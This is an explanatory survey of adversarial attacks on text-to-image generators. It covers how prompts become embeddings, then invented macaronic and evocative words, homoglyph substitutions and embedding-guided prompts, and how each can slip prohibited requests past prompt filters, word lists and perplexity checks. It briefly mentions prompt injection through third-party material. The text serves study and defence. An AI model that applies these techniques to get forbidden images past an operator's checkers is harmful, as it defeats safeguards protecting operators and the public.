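# Adversarial attacks on text-to-image generators: prompt-based and embedding-based methods compared

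## How an image generator reads a prompt, and where it can be attacked

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces an image from a written description, called the prompt. An adversarial attack is an input built to make the generator draw something its user or operator does not want, such as a butterfly when the prompt asks for a bird, or a picture the operator forbids. Attackers use odd words, small changes to an ordinary prompt, numbers computed inside the model, and instructions hidden in material that the system processes for someone else. These attacks all act during image generation. Tampering with a model's training data is a separate subject.

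Most of the research concerns Stable Diffusion, a generator anyone can download. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, attribute this focus to the model's wide use and cite an estimate that it had made over 12 billion images, 80% of the AI images on the internet. The sizes below are for version 1, which is the easiest to explain. Later generators often have different encoders and larger networks, but they also turn text into vectors and vectors into an image.

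### From words to vectors

Calvin University's teaching notebook *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive* uses the prompt "A watercolor painting of an otter". A tokeniser first converts the text to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Stable Diffusion 1 uses the tokeniser from CLIP, an OpenAI model that links text and images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) gives the size of CLIP's vocabulary as 49,152. Byte-pair encoding builds this vocabulary by merging characters that often occur together, so a common word tends to be one token, while a rare, misspelled or invented word is split into several. The tokeniser accepts any text and turns even a nonsense string into a sequence of valid tokens.

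The row has a fixed length of 77 positions, including a start marker and an end marker, according to *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021). Calvin University's notebook cuts longer prompts to fit and pads shorter ones with filler. If each of the six words in the otter prompt is a single token, the words and markers take eight positions and filler takes the other 69.

Next the text encoder, the network that turns tokens into vectors, looks up a list of 768 numbers for each token. It then adds a vector that encodes the token's position, as *TuneVLSeg* (2024) describes, and passes the result through a stack of transformer layers, twelve of them in Stable Diffusion 1. In these layers, CLIP lets information flow between positions only from earlier ones to later ones. A word added at the end of a prompt can therefore change only the vectors from its own position onward, while a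 change to the first word can affect almost all the vectors.

The text encoder outputs the prompt embedding, which is 77 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 59,136 numbers in all. *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains that Stable Diffusion uses the entire sequence, including the filler. For the otter prompt, 70 of the 77 vectors come after the last word, and each of those can carry information about the whole phrase.

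CLIP's makers had another use in mind for the encoder. Radford and colleagues trained it together with an image encoder on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. For each batch of $N$ pairs, training raised the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowered that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones; with their batch size of 32,768, that is over a billion mismatches at a time. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way:

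$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The CLIP score, a common automatic estimate of how well an image fits a prompt, is the cosine similarity between a single vector for the prompt and one for the image, often multiplied by a constant. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. CLIP derives the prompt's single vector from the end marker, but Stable Diffusion uses all 77 vectors from the text encoder. Two prompts can therefore have similar single vectors and still affect the generator differently.

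CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, written by two of the model's developers, describes the text encoder as fixed and pretrained. It is the public CLIP encoder, and training the image generator did not change it. Anyone can therefore compute the embeddings of thousands of candidate prompts on their own machine without generating an image. This is much of the reason later attacks need so little computation.

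### From noise to an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model. It learned to remove noise from pictures, and it makes a new picture by starting from pure noise. To save computation, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) moved this process from pixels to a compressed version of the image, called the latent. In Stable Diffusion 1, an image of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each contains 786,432 numbers, while its latent contains 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384.

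During training, the program adds random noise $\epsilon$ to the latent of a captioned image, and a network called the denoiser estimates what that noise was. The denoiser is a function of three things, the noisy latent $z_t$, the time step $t$ (how far the noising has gone) and the prompt embedding $c$:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,c)$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared error $\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2$. To generate an image, the program uses a number called the seed to draw a latent of pure noise, then removes part of the estimated noise at each step. Calvin University's notebook uses 30 steps to generate its otter image. A decoder then expands the finished latent into pixels.

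The prompt reaches the denoiser through cross-attention. At each position in the latent, the denoiser computes a weight for each of the 77 prompt vectors and takes in their weighted average. Rombach and colleagues write this as $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^{T}/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $Q$ comes from the latent, $K$ and $V$ come from the prompt embedding, and $d$ is a scaling constant. The operation works the same way whether or not the 77 vectors came from text.

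Left at that, the prompt's influence tends to be weak. The remedy is classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. The denoiser runs twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the program exaggerates the difference. *Implementing and Experimenting with Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) gives the formula in its text-to-image form:

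$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

When the guidance scale $s$ is set to 1, the formula returns the ordinary estimate for the prompt. Higher settings push the image further from what the model would draw with no prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the scale as $1+w$.) The model must be trained on some examples without captions for the empty prompt to work, so CompVis dropped the text from 10% of the training examples for versions 1-3 and 1-4. Its examples usually use a scale of 7.5. If the estimate at one point in the latent is 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.24 with the otter prompt, the guided value is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.04 = 0.50. Guidance multiplies the whole difference of 0.04, including any part that comes from a stray token.

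With 30 steps and two evaluations per step, generating one image takes 60 runs of the denoiser but only one pass of the text encoder.

### The system around the generator

Commercial services rarely give users direct access to the generator. *JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues), a benchmark for attacks on these systems, models a deployed system as three parts in sequence. A prompt checker $C_p$ examines the text and returns 1 for "allowed" or 0 for "blocked". If it returns 1, the generator $D$ makes an image. An image checker $C_i$ then examines the image and also returns 1 or 0. The user receives the image only if both checkers return 1.

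An attack, in this scheme, is a function $J$ that turns a prohibited prompt $p$ into an adversarial prompt $J(p)$. Jin and colleagues require five things before they call it successful:

- $C_p(J(p))=1$: the adversarial prompt passes the prompt checker.
- The image $D(J(p))$ contains prohibited content.
- $C_i(D(J(p)))=1$: the image passes the image checker.
- $\mathrm{Judger}(D(J(p)))=1$: a separate judge finds the image harmful.
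- $\mathrm{Align}(p,D(J(p)))=1$: the image matches what the original prompt asked for.

An attack succeeds only if the image checker classifies the image as safe and the judge classifies the same image as harmful, so one of them must be wrong in every success. The alignment condition is stricter in its formal definition than it can be in an experiment, because the benchmark defines alignment as a score from 0 to 1 and the experimenter has to choose the score at which an image counts as a match.

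This gives two rates, which reports of attacks often confuse. The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that get through every checker, whatever the image shows. The attack success rate counts only those that also produce the intended image. If an attacker wants a butterfly from a service that forbids them, a prompt that gets through but produces a sparrow counts towards the bypass rate but not the attack success rate. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues count any harmful image that gets through as a success and report its alignment with the original request as a separate figure.

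The checkers protect only a system that an operator runs. A person who runs a private copy of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* controls the tokeniser, the text encoder, the denoiser, the autoencoder (which holds the decoder) and the safety checker, each of which has its own folder in the public file listing.

### Points of entry, access and aims

An attacker can intervene at four places along this path.

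| Point of entry | What the attacker supplies | What the attacker needs | What a prompt checker has to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Words, including invented, misspelled or foreign ones | A text box | The full prompt |
| The choice of tokens | A sequence picked from the vocabulary by a search, then written out as text | The tokeniser, and usually a text encoder or many queries | The full prompt, which may read as gibberish |
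| The prompt embedding | Vectors | Control of the running model | No text |
| Third-party material | Instructions in a web page, document or image | A system that processes such material | The prompt that results, if the system checks it |

Zhang and colleagues sort changes to the text into changes to characters (a typo), words (a replacement or an addition) and whole sentences (a rewriting). People can try such changes by hand, but a search over tokens soon becomes too large for that. There are 49,152 possibilities for one extra token and about 3 × 10²³ for five, so attackers need a way to identify promising substitutions. Prompt injection, the last row of the table, became possible when companies put language models in front of their generators. OpenAI, for example, integrated its generator DALL·E with ChatGPT (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2025, *Responsible Diffusion*). Where such a language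 model writes the final prompt, anyone whose text reaches the model may influence the picture.

How well an attacker can search depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how to change each input number to get closer to a goal. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and look at the resulting images. Wei and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker obtains the denoiser's intermediate outputs but not its parameters. An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can use a transfer attack, which involves developing a prompt on a model they can inspect and then trying it on the target, in the hope that the two respond alike.

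Attackers also have different goals. For the prompt "a bird on a branch", someone testing robustness may accept any wrong image, such as a teapot or an empty branch. Zhang and colleagues describe one search for this purpose that lowers the cosine similarity between the altered prompt and the original in CLIP's embedding space, regardless of where the altered prompt ends up. Producing a chosen wrong image, such as a butterfly, is harder because the search has to reach a specific target rather than just move away from the original. An attacker who wants a prohibited image also has to reach a specific target, and has to get past the checkers as well.

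Papers classify the aims of attacks differently. Zhang and colleagues recognise only untargeted and targeted attacks, and define targeted attacks as getting malicious content past safeguards, which excludes harmless targets such as the butterfly. Wei and colleagues distinguish attacks that produce incorrect results, which they call adversarial attacks, from those that produce unsafe content, which they call jailbreaks. Keeping three aims apart avoids unfairly comparing the success rates of methods that must get past a filter with those of methods that don't have to, such as one that turns birds into arbitrary objects.

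### Two meanings of "embedding-based"

Writers use "embedding-based attack" for two techniques that have little in common in practice.

An attacker can use the embedding input, also known as a soft prompt, to feed the model vectors that correspond to no text. Hobbyists do something similar for harmless ends with textual inversion. *Stable Diffusion Pipelines and Deep Dive*, a set of course notes, explains how this method adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains its vector on a few sample images. The notes include an example that loads one such vector for a style of watercolour portrait. That vector enters before the encoder's layers, but an attacker who controls the program can also replace the 77 vectors that the encoder outputs. Either way, the attacker must be able to change values inside the running model or persuade someone who can to load a file. Neither method works through a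 website that accepts only typed text.

The other is the embedding-guided prompt, which the attacker finds by using a text encoder to search for ordinary tokens whose prompt embedding lies close to a chosen target. The attacker needs an encoder for the search but only a text box to submit the prompt, which faces the same prompt checker as any other.

Vectors vary continuously, so an attacker with access to gradients can adjust an embedding input in steps as small as needed. Tokens are discrete, and the sequences a vocabulary allows produce only scattered points in the 59,136-dimensional space. An embedding-guided prompt can therefore usually only approximate its target, but an attacker can type it.

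The two meanings also make the labels for access confusing. Ring-A-Bell extracts a representation of a concept and looks for prompts that carry it. Jin and colleagues list it among white-box attacks but call it model-agnostic elsewhere in the same paper. Both descriptions make some sense, because a method may need full access to an encoder but none to the generator it targets. Anyone can get full access to a public encoder, such as CLIP's, by downloading it.

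### Cost, reliability and detectability

Attacks differ in the number of queries they send to the target system, the computing time they use, and the access and skill they require, and these are hard to convert into one another. Typing a synonym takes almost nothing. A gradient search may need a graphics processor and a programmer but no queries until the end. A black-box search may need hundreds of generated images, each of which takes time, may cost money and gives the operator a chance to notice the account. Computing time depends heavily on where the search takes place, since a search that stays in the text encoder avoids the 60 denoiser runs that the notebook's set-up uses for each picture.

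A reliable attack succeeds across prompts, seeds and models. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2024) treats a generator as a function from a text to a probability distribution over images, and an attack shifts that distribution. Suppose each altered prompt yields a butterfly on one seed in ten. A study that draws one image per prompt will record 10% success, while a study that draws ten and counts any butterfly as a success will record about 65%, because $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they use the same counting rule. A result on one model is also weak evidence about another with a different encoder, yet an attacker who cannot inspect the target depends on attacks transferring between models.

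If an attacker searches for high similarity in CLIP's space and then reports a high CLIP score, the same model has guided the attack and judged its success. A different classifier or a human judge gives a more independent assessment. Ho and Salimans raised a similar doubt about an older form of guidance, which followed the gradient of an image classifier, suggesting that it might score well on classifier-based measures because it fools the classifier.

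Detectability, or how easily an attack is noticed, depends on who or what is checking. A human reader will notice a string of gibberish, but a word list, which blocks prompts that contain forbidden terms, will let it through if it contains none of them. A classifier, a model trained to sort prompts into acceptable and unacceptable, can respond to meaning as well as to particular words. An image checker examines only the generated picture. When the input is an embedding, the picture is all there is to check, unless the operator also inspects vectors.

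A perplexity test looks for text that is improbable as language. A language model assigns each token $x_i$ a probability given the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a prompt of $N$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Bigr)$$

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. The operator blocks prompts whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Because the formula averages over the prompt, one unlikely token raises the perplexity much more in a short prompt than in a long one. If one token has a probability of one in a million and the rest have a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is about 121 for a prompt of six tokens but only about 26 for a prompt of 40. The threshold is also hard to set because honest users often don't write in sentences. One of the sample prompts on CompVis' model card is "Astronaut in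 a jungle, cold color palette, muted colors, detailed, 8k". A strict test may block people who write like that, and it will still pass an attack phrased in fluent English.

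## 2022: made-up words that produce predictable images

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI introduced in 2022, drew lettering badly. When a prompt called for a sign or a caption, the picture usually contained strings that looked like words but belonged to no language. In *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, Daras and Dimakis (2022), who had only black-box access to the model, copied some of these strings and submitted them as prompts. A few repeatedly produced the same kind of picture.

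### Garbled lettering as a prompt

Daras and Dimakis looked for a string that meant "vegetables" by prompting for a book with that word written on it, or for people talking about vegetables with subtitles, and transcribing the lettering that appeared. The prompt "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles" gave them "Vicootes", which produced vegetables when they submitted it alone, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which tended to produce birds. Repeating the farmers prompt gave them "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons". About half the resulting images showed bugs or pests, and most of the rest showed other animals. When they joined the bird phrase to the bug phrase with the word "eating", some images showed birds eating bugs.

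Daras and Dimakis concluded that DALL-E 2 seemed to have developed a hidden vocabulary. The farmers picture only partly fits this idea, because its caption was about vegetables and one of its two strings produced images of birds. They suggested that the farmers might be discussing birds that interfere with their crops. It is at least as plausible that the lettering had little to do with the caption. A picture of two whales talking about food was a better match. Its lettering, which they read as roughly "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea", produced images of seafood.

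Daras and Dimakis reported that some strings gave unrelated images when resubmitted, and that finding a dependable one took a lot of trial and selection. Even the bird phrase sometimes gave flying insects when the prompt also named an artistic style. They argued that a handful of working strings was still a security problem, since gibberish might get past a prompt filter. They also conjectured that CLIP's text encoder places "Apoploe vesrreaitais" close to "bird", but they could not check this without access to the model's internals.

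Daras also described the results in a Twitter thread that spread widely, and other researchers soon objected. One of them, Benjamin Hilton, found that adding "3D render" to the bug prompt gave sea creatures and rocks, according to Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand*. His best guess was that the results were due to chance, or perhaps that the bird phrase looks like the two-part Latin name of a species. Joscha Bach (2022) accepted that the phrase produced birds but called its connection to the lettering spurious, because DALL-E 2 drew different strings every time.

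Outsiders also had trouble checking the claim. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language?* pointed out that few people had access to DALL-E 2, and those who did chose which images to share. The article also noted that the model always produces an image because it cannot reject a prompt as meaningless.

AI Weirdness' *Reading tea leaves* describes an informal test of made-up strings in DALL-E 2. The string "wltlttf", which an old neural network had generated as a paint colour name, produced a crisp, identifiable set of images even though it did not come from a picture. A consistent set of images is therefore poor evidence that a string has a meaning. Strings taken from DALL-E 2's own pictures gave mixed results. "Te at Ecnge", from a picture of a message in tea leaves, produced cups of tea, tea plants and one stork, while the label beside a snail in a chart of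 mammals produced food in bowls and grand buildings. The blog's author still guessed that the lettering was not wholly random, partly because a garbled word shares letters with the original.

### Words built from translations

In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, Millière (2022) started with a subject and built a made-up word for it, whereas Daras and Dimakis had to wait for a useful string to appear. One of his two methods is macaronic prompting, named after an old term for writing that mixes languages. It joins pieces of the words for one thing in several languages into a string that most readers cannot interpret.

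For birds, Millière used the Italian *uccelli*, the French *oiseaux*, the German *Vögel* and the Spanish *pájaros*. The table shows which source words the letters in three of his made-up words came from, leaving out accents.

| Source word | Piece in "uccoisegeljaros" | Pieces in "voiscellpajaraux" | Piece in "oisvogajaro" |
|---|---|---|---|
| uccelli | ucc | cell | none |
| oiseaux | oise | ois, aux | ois |
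| vogel | gel | v | vog |
| pajaros | jaros | pajar | ajaro |

All three words produced images of birds in DALL-E 2. No piece in the table is a complete word for "bird" in any of the four languages, and a filter that searches for those words would find none. A person who knows French and Spanish might still guess the meaning of "oisvogajaro".

Millière lists nine more subjects, including "insekafetti" for bugs, "farpapmaripterling" for butterflies and "eidelucertlagarzard" for lizards. Two of them, education and exasperation, are abstract. The words also worked inside English sentences, though less reliably. "An eidelucertlagarzard eating a maripofarterling" is a prompt for a lizard eating a butterfly. A reader can tell from the English words that one thing is eating another, but not what either thing is. Blends within a single language also worked, such as "creepooky" from "creepy" and "spooky",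 but most English speakers could guess what those mean.

The paper shows sample images but reports no success rates. Millière judged by eye, from a few pictures, that one word works just as well as another. He says the samples for his nine further subjects were not cherry-picked, but they are small. The paper prints four images for "uccoisegeljaros", and a word that produced birds only half the time would still produce four birds in one set of four out of 16, on average. Millière also did not test any word on a working filter. He warns that such words could get past one because they contain no listed word. The general idea was still in use in January 2026, when *MacPrompt* reported success of up to 92% in one category on Stable Diffusion models.

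### Words that imitate a vocabulary

Millière's other method, evocative prompting, imitates the general look of a vocabulary, such as the endings of Latin species names, and needs no pieces of real words. Invented names of this kind produced pictures of organisms. Invented drug names, such as "vacyloraxin", and invented place names had similar effects. "Woldenbüchel" produced views of a German or Austrian village, "Valtorigiano" an old Italian town, and "Beaussoncour" a historic French one.

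These words give much less control. A false Latin name produces an image of some living thing, but the attacker can't choose which. Adding recognisable English narrows the result. "Flyosus wingensis" gave flying insects, and "cutiosus adorablensis" gave cute mammals. But the English roots also make the words easy for a person to read and easier for a word list to catch. Millière therefore considered macaronic words the more serious threat.

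If Hilton's guess is right and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" works because it looks like a species name, then it is an evocative prompt that Daras and Dimakis found by accident. That would also help to explain why it sometimes produced images of insects.

### From DALL-E 2 to DALL-E mini

Millière also tried his words on DALL-E mini, a much smaller public model. Its name is misleading, since it is not a diffusion model, was trained on different data, and uses the tokeniser from the language model BART, which may split words differently from CLIP's. Several macaronic words worked on both generators.

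Other made-up words did not transfer between models. "Farpapmaripterling", which combines pieces of the Italian, French, Spanish and German words for butterfly (*farfalla*, *papillon*, *mariposa* and *Schmetterling*), produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini. "Maripofarterling", which drops the French piece and changes the order, produced butterflies in both. Millière does not explain the mushrooms, and an attacker could not have predicted from the words themselves which one would transfer.

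Millière suggests a reason for another failure, in which DALL-E mini produced houses for both the bird word "voiscellpajaraux" and the lizard word "eidelucertlagarzard". The houses looked French, and he thought the words did too. The smaller model may have responded to the overall look of each string, while DALL-E 2 responded to its pieces. If so, the same string can be a macaronic prompt for one generator and an evocative prompt for another. Words that worked on DALL-E mini also seemed to work on DALL-E 2, so Millière conjectured that larger models are more vulnerable.

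### Shared tokens as the cause

Millière's main explanation is subword tokenisation. CLIP's tokeniser splits rare words into pieces, and training on internet captions in many languages gives those pieces associations. When *pájaros* appears in captions for photographs of birds, training changes the vectors of its pieces. A piece may then keep some of its association with birds in a new string. Pieces from four languages probably work better together than one alone, because birds are the one thing they have in common.

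This explanation may apply to "Apoploe vesrreaitais", which begins with the first three letters of Apodidae (the swift family) followed by the first three of Ploceidae (the weaverbird family). Millière ran the phrase and both family names through CLIP's tokeniser and found that the phrase shares initial tokens with both names. He claims only that this may explain part of the effect. The rest of the phrase has no such derivation, and he did not test what happens when the shared tokens are removed or put into an unrelated string.

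Millière found that "voiscellpajaraux" and "oisvogajaro" produced birds as readily as "uccoisegeljaros", even though they ignore the boundaries at which the tokeniser cuts the four source words. This counts against a strict version of the explanation, in which the effect depends entirely on exact tokens, but less strongly than it may seem, because the tokeniser splits each new string afresh. A word built without regard to token boundaries may still contain a token associated with birds, and a word built along those boundaries may lose one when its neighbours merge differently. Millière does not report how the tokeniser divided the two words that ignore the boundaries. A decisive test would compare how often birds appear for many strings that share letters but no tokens with the source words, and for many that share both.

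Other evidence also suggests that tokens are only part of the cause. Some macaronic words worked on DALL-E mini despite its different tokeniser, and evocative words need not contain any meaningful piece of a real word. The text encoder processes tokens in combination, so it can learn that certain letter patterns are typical of species names or French towns. An attacker who joins pieces of translations probably exploits both effects.

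### One word in several roles

A person who reads "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" settles on one meaning of "bat" and drops the other. Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022), in *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, showed that DALL-E 2 often keeps both. They wrote 17 prompts around words with two meanings and generated 12 images for each. In 80.3% of the images both meanings appeared, so the stadium picture would contain the animal and a baseball bat. (The paper gives the total as 216 images, though 17 times 12 is 204.)

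They also measured how often a word affects objects it does not describe. "A fish and a gold ingot" produced golden fish in all 12 images, while the control prompt "a fish and an ingot" produced none. Across six such pairs of prompts, the stray property appeared in 97.2% of test images and 15.2% of control images. In ten further pairs, the stray property came from an object. For example, a zebra near a street led to a pedestrian crossing in 10 of 12 images. Across these ten pairs, the property appeared in 92.5% of test images and 6.6% of control images.

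Rassin and colleagues wrote these prompts to bring out the problem, so the rates do not measure how often it affects ordinary use. The controls do show that the chosen words caused the extra content. DALL-E 2 seems to let everything associated with a word contribute to the picture, which helps explain why made-up words work. The fragments of four words for "bird" in "uccoisegeljaros" can contribute in the same way, whereas a generator that used only one interpretation of each word might have no interpretation to use.

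One example from Rassin and colleagues uses only ordinary words. Given the prompt "A tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site", DALL-E 2 drew two kinds of crane, the bird and the machine, though the prompt never uses the word "crane". The description evoked the bird, whose name in turn evoked the machine. In preliminary trials, DALL-E mini did not reproduce these effects and Stable Diffusion showed them less often. The researchers suspected that both models only looked better because they followed prompts less closely.

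### Controlled studies of invented words

Later experiments used hundreds of invented words and counted the results. Several concern sound symbolism, a link between the sound of a word and its meaning. People asked to match the names "kiki" and "bouba" to a spiky shape and a round one overwhelmingly call the spiky shape "kiki". Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, tested whether CLIP and Stable Diffusion have similar associations with written words.

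The experimenters built their words from two sets of letters. Sharp words used the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x with the vowels e, i and a, and round words used b, d, g, m, n and l with o, u and a. Each word has three syllables, and the last repeats the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo". Six consonants and three vowels make 18 syllables, so each set contains 18 × 18 = 324 words. The experimenters prompted Stable Diffusion with "a 3D rendering of a [word] shaped object" and averaged the CLIP vectors of several images for each word.

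They added the CLIP vectors of ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and subtracted those of ten such as "round" and "plump", which gave a direction in CLIP's space from round to sharp. A word's score is the cosine similarity between this direction and the vector for the word or its images. A randomly chosen sharp word outscored a randomly chosen round one 74% of the time for Stable Diffusion and 77% of the time for CLIP, compared with 50% by chance. The tendency is clear across 648 words but not reliable for any single word.

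People found the tendency harder to see. Alper and Averbuch-Elor showed participants pairs of images from Stable Diffusion and asked which invented word had produced which image. For "kiki" and "bouba", 100 participants were right 73% of the time. For random pairs from the larger sets, 75 participants were right 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A statistical model that allowed for differences between questions and between respondents gave higher estimates, 89% and 78%. The raw figures better indicate what a user would notice. They also avoid the circularity of the automatic score, which uses CLIP to evaluate a generator built on CLIP.

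Other researchers have disputed the result. *What does Kiki look like?* (2024) found limited evidence of the effect in four models that link images and text, and noted that a tokeniser may split an invented syllable into parts with the wrong associations. In *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef (2025) tested two versions of CLIP with pairs of drawings that differ only in whether curves or straight lines join the points. They counted a pair as correct only if the model matched both drawings to a suitable word. The models succeeded about 80% of the time with English adjectives but mostly performed at chance with invented words, including ones made by Alper and Averbuch-Elor's recipe.

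The two results are less contradictory than they look, because Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether CLIP picks a suitable word for a drawing and did not generate any images. They suspect that the 2023 method detects regularities in English spelling rather than a human-like link between sound and shape. They cite a Japanese replication that found no effect, and note that the supposedly sharp sound "p" occurs in Japanese words for chubby things, such as *pocha-pocha*. Regularities in spelling are enough for someone who wants to steer a generator, because evocative prompting depends on them.

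*Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) adds the comparison with random strings that the 2022 dispute lacked. This single-author preprint tests 200 invented words built from English sound patterns, such as "cr-" in "crash" and "crush" or "-oid" in "android". Its controls are 100 pronounceable random words and 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants. Fraser also included four known words and generated 16 images for each word or string in Stable Diffusion 1.5, for a total of 5,664. Fraser measures a word's consistency as the share of its images whose nearest neighbour in the whole collection, by CLIP similarity, comes from the same word.

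| Type of word | Number of words | Mean consistency | Median consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known words (such as "mushroom") | 4 | 0.672 | 0.688 |
| English sound patterns | 200 | 0.371 | 0.313 |
| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.063 |
| Random, unpronounceable | 50 | 0.141 | 0.000 |

If the images bore no relation to the words, an image's nearest neighbour would come from the same word about 0.3% of the time, since only 15 of the other 5,663 images do. Strings of consonants averaged 14%, which agrees with the paint-colour test, where a meaningless string still gave a recognisable set of pictures. Their median was zero, so most of the strings produced scattered images and a minority raised the average. Words with English sound patterns did clearly better, and the gap between them and the pronounceable random words is too large to be due to chance.

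It is doubtful that sound explains the gap. Seven of the 200 words scored a perfect 1.0, and Fraser excluded four of them because they had a real-world source. "Skogum", for instance, produced forests, and *skog* is Swedish for "forest". Fraser also excluded "crashor" because it contains "crash", but kept "crashax", which contains it too, and "broomix", which contains "broom". Shared tokens could explain the results for both kept words. They could also explain much of the difference between the groups, because words made from common English patterns are more likely to contain pieces of real English words.

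The measure also does not show whether anyone could have predicted the picture. "Crashax" produced off-road vehicles in all 16 images, but Fraser explained why only after seeing them. A word that reliably produces dune buggies does not help an attacker who wants a butterfly. Macaronic prompting has an advantage over found lettering and words built from sound because it starts from the intended subject. No study here measures how often a macaronic word for a harmless subject produces what its author intended.

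### Rejecting unknown words

The most drastic of the defences Millière considered is to reject any prompt that contains a word missing from a comprehensive multilingual vocabulary list. Unlike a list of forbidden words, this rule would stop "uccoisegeljaros", the false Latin names and the lettering from DALL-E 2's pictures without anyone having to work out what they evoke.

As Millière notes, a rule that blocks words missing from a list would also block many proper names and simple typing errors. "Woldenbüchel" is invented, but the list might also lack a small German village with a similar name, a surname, a pet's name or a new medicine. Suppose one honest prompt in 20 contains a name or a misspelling that the list lacks, and one prompt in 10,000 contains a nonce word meant as an attack. The rule would then block about 500 honest prompts for every attack it stopped. The operator could suggest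 a corrected spelling instead of refusing, which would help with "buterfly" but not with a surname. Adding more names to the list would block fewer honest prompts but also give attackers more rare strings to combine.

The rule also misses attacks made of real words, such as the prompt about the long-legged bird and the construction site. Millière's other suggestions examine the picture. One is to run an image classifier on the output. The other is to use the shared space of text and images to find the concepts that match the picture, then compare them with a list of forbidden terms. Either would detect a butterfly whether the prompt used the English word or "farpapmaripterling", but the operator would have to generate the image before blocking it.

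## 2022 to 2023: small changes to a prompt that change the image

An attacker can keep a prompt's wording and change only a few of its characters. The simplest version requires only the ability to enter a prompt. In *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022) replaced one letter in a prompt with an identical-looking letter from another script.

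### Look-alike letters from other scripts

The Unicode standard assigns a number to each character. The Latin, Greek and Cyrillic capital A look identical on most screens but have different numbers (U+0041, U+0391 and U+0410). Characters that look alike but have different numbers are called homoglyphs.

When the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" was written entirely in Latin letters, DALL-E 2 drew cities in various styles. When the first letter was a Greek A instead, it drew cities with traditional Greek architecture, two of which looked like Athens. "A photo of a flag" tended to produce American flags, and the same substitution produced Greek ones.

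Struppek and colleagues measured this shift in Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 30 short prompts about people, buildings and other subjects, such as "A small # town". They generated images $x_i$ without the # and images $\tilde x_i$ with a homoglyph in its place, using the same seeds. They then compared both with a text $z_i$ that names the culture, such as "A small Greek town". With $S$ for the cosine similarity between an image and a text, the measure is

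$$\text{Relative Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{S(\tilde x_i,z_i)-S(x_i,z_i)}{S(x_i,z_i)}$$

If the similarity rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 25%. To make the test less circular, the researchers computed $S$ with a CLIP model trained on different data from the one inside Stable Diffusion. The Greek letter mainly affected buildings, the Korean and African ones strongly affected depictions of people, and the Cyrillic one had the weakest effect overall. The prompts all concern things that differ between countries, which makes a positive result more likely than with a prompt such as "a bird on a branch", where a Greek version is harder to define.

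The text encoder causes this effect. Struppek and colleagues subtracted the embedding of a Latin "o" from that of its Korean look-alike and added the difference to the embedding of a plain English prompt. The images took on Korean features although the text had not changed. In CLIP's embedding space, letters from each of five scripts are also closer than Latin letters to words for the matching culture, by 1.07 to 1.86 standard deviations. A multilingual version of CLIP, trained on a hundred languages, had no significant association of this kind. In mostly English training data, a Greek letter probably appears mainly in captions about Greece, whereas in multilingual data it appears in captions about all subjects.

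Homoglyphs can also remove an object. With a Cyrillic B in "Big Ben in the rain", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the clock tower, probably because changing a letter in a name stops the tokeniser from producing the name's usual token. To hide New York, the researchers had to change a letter in each word. The Greek A probably works differently, adding an association and leaving the rest of the prompt intact, because it replaces an article, which carries little meaning.

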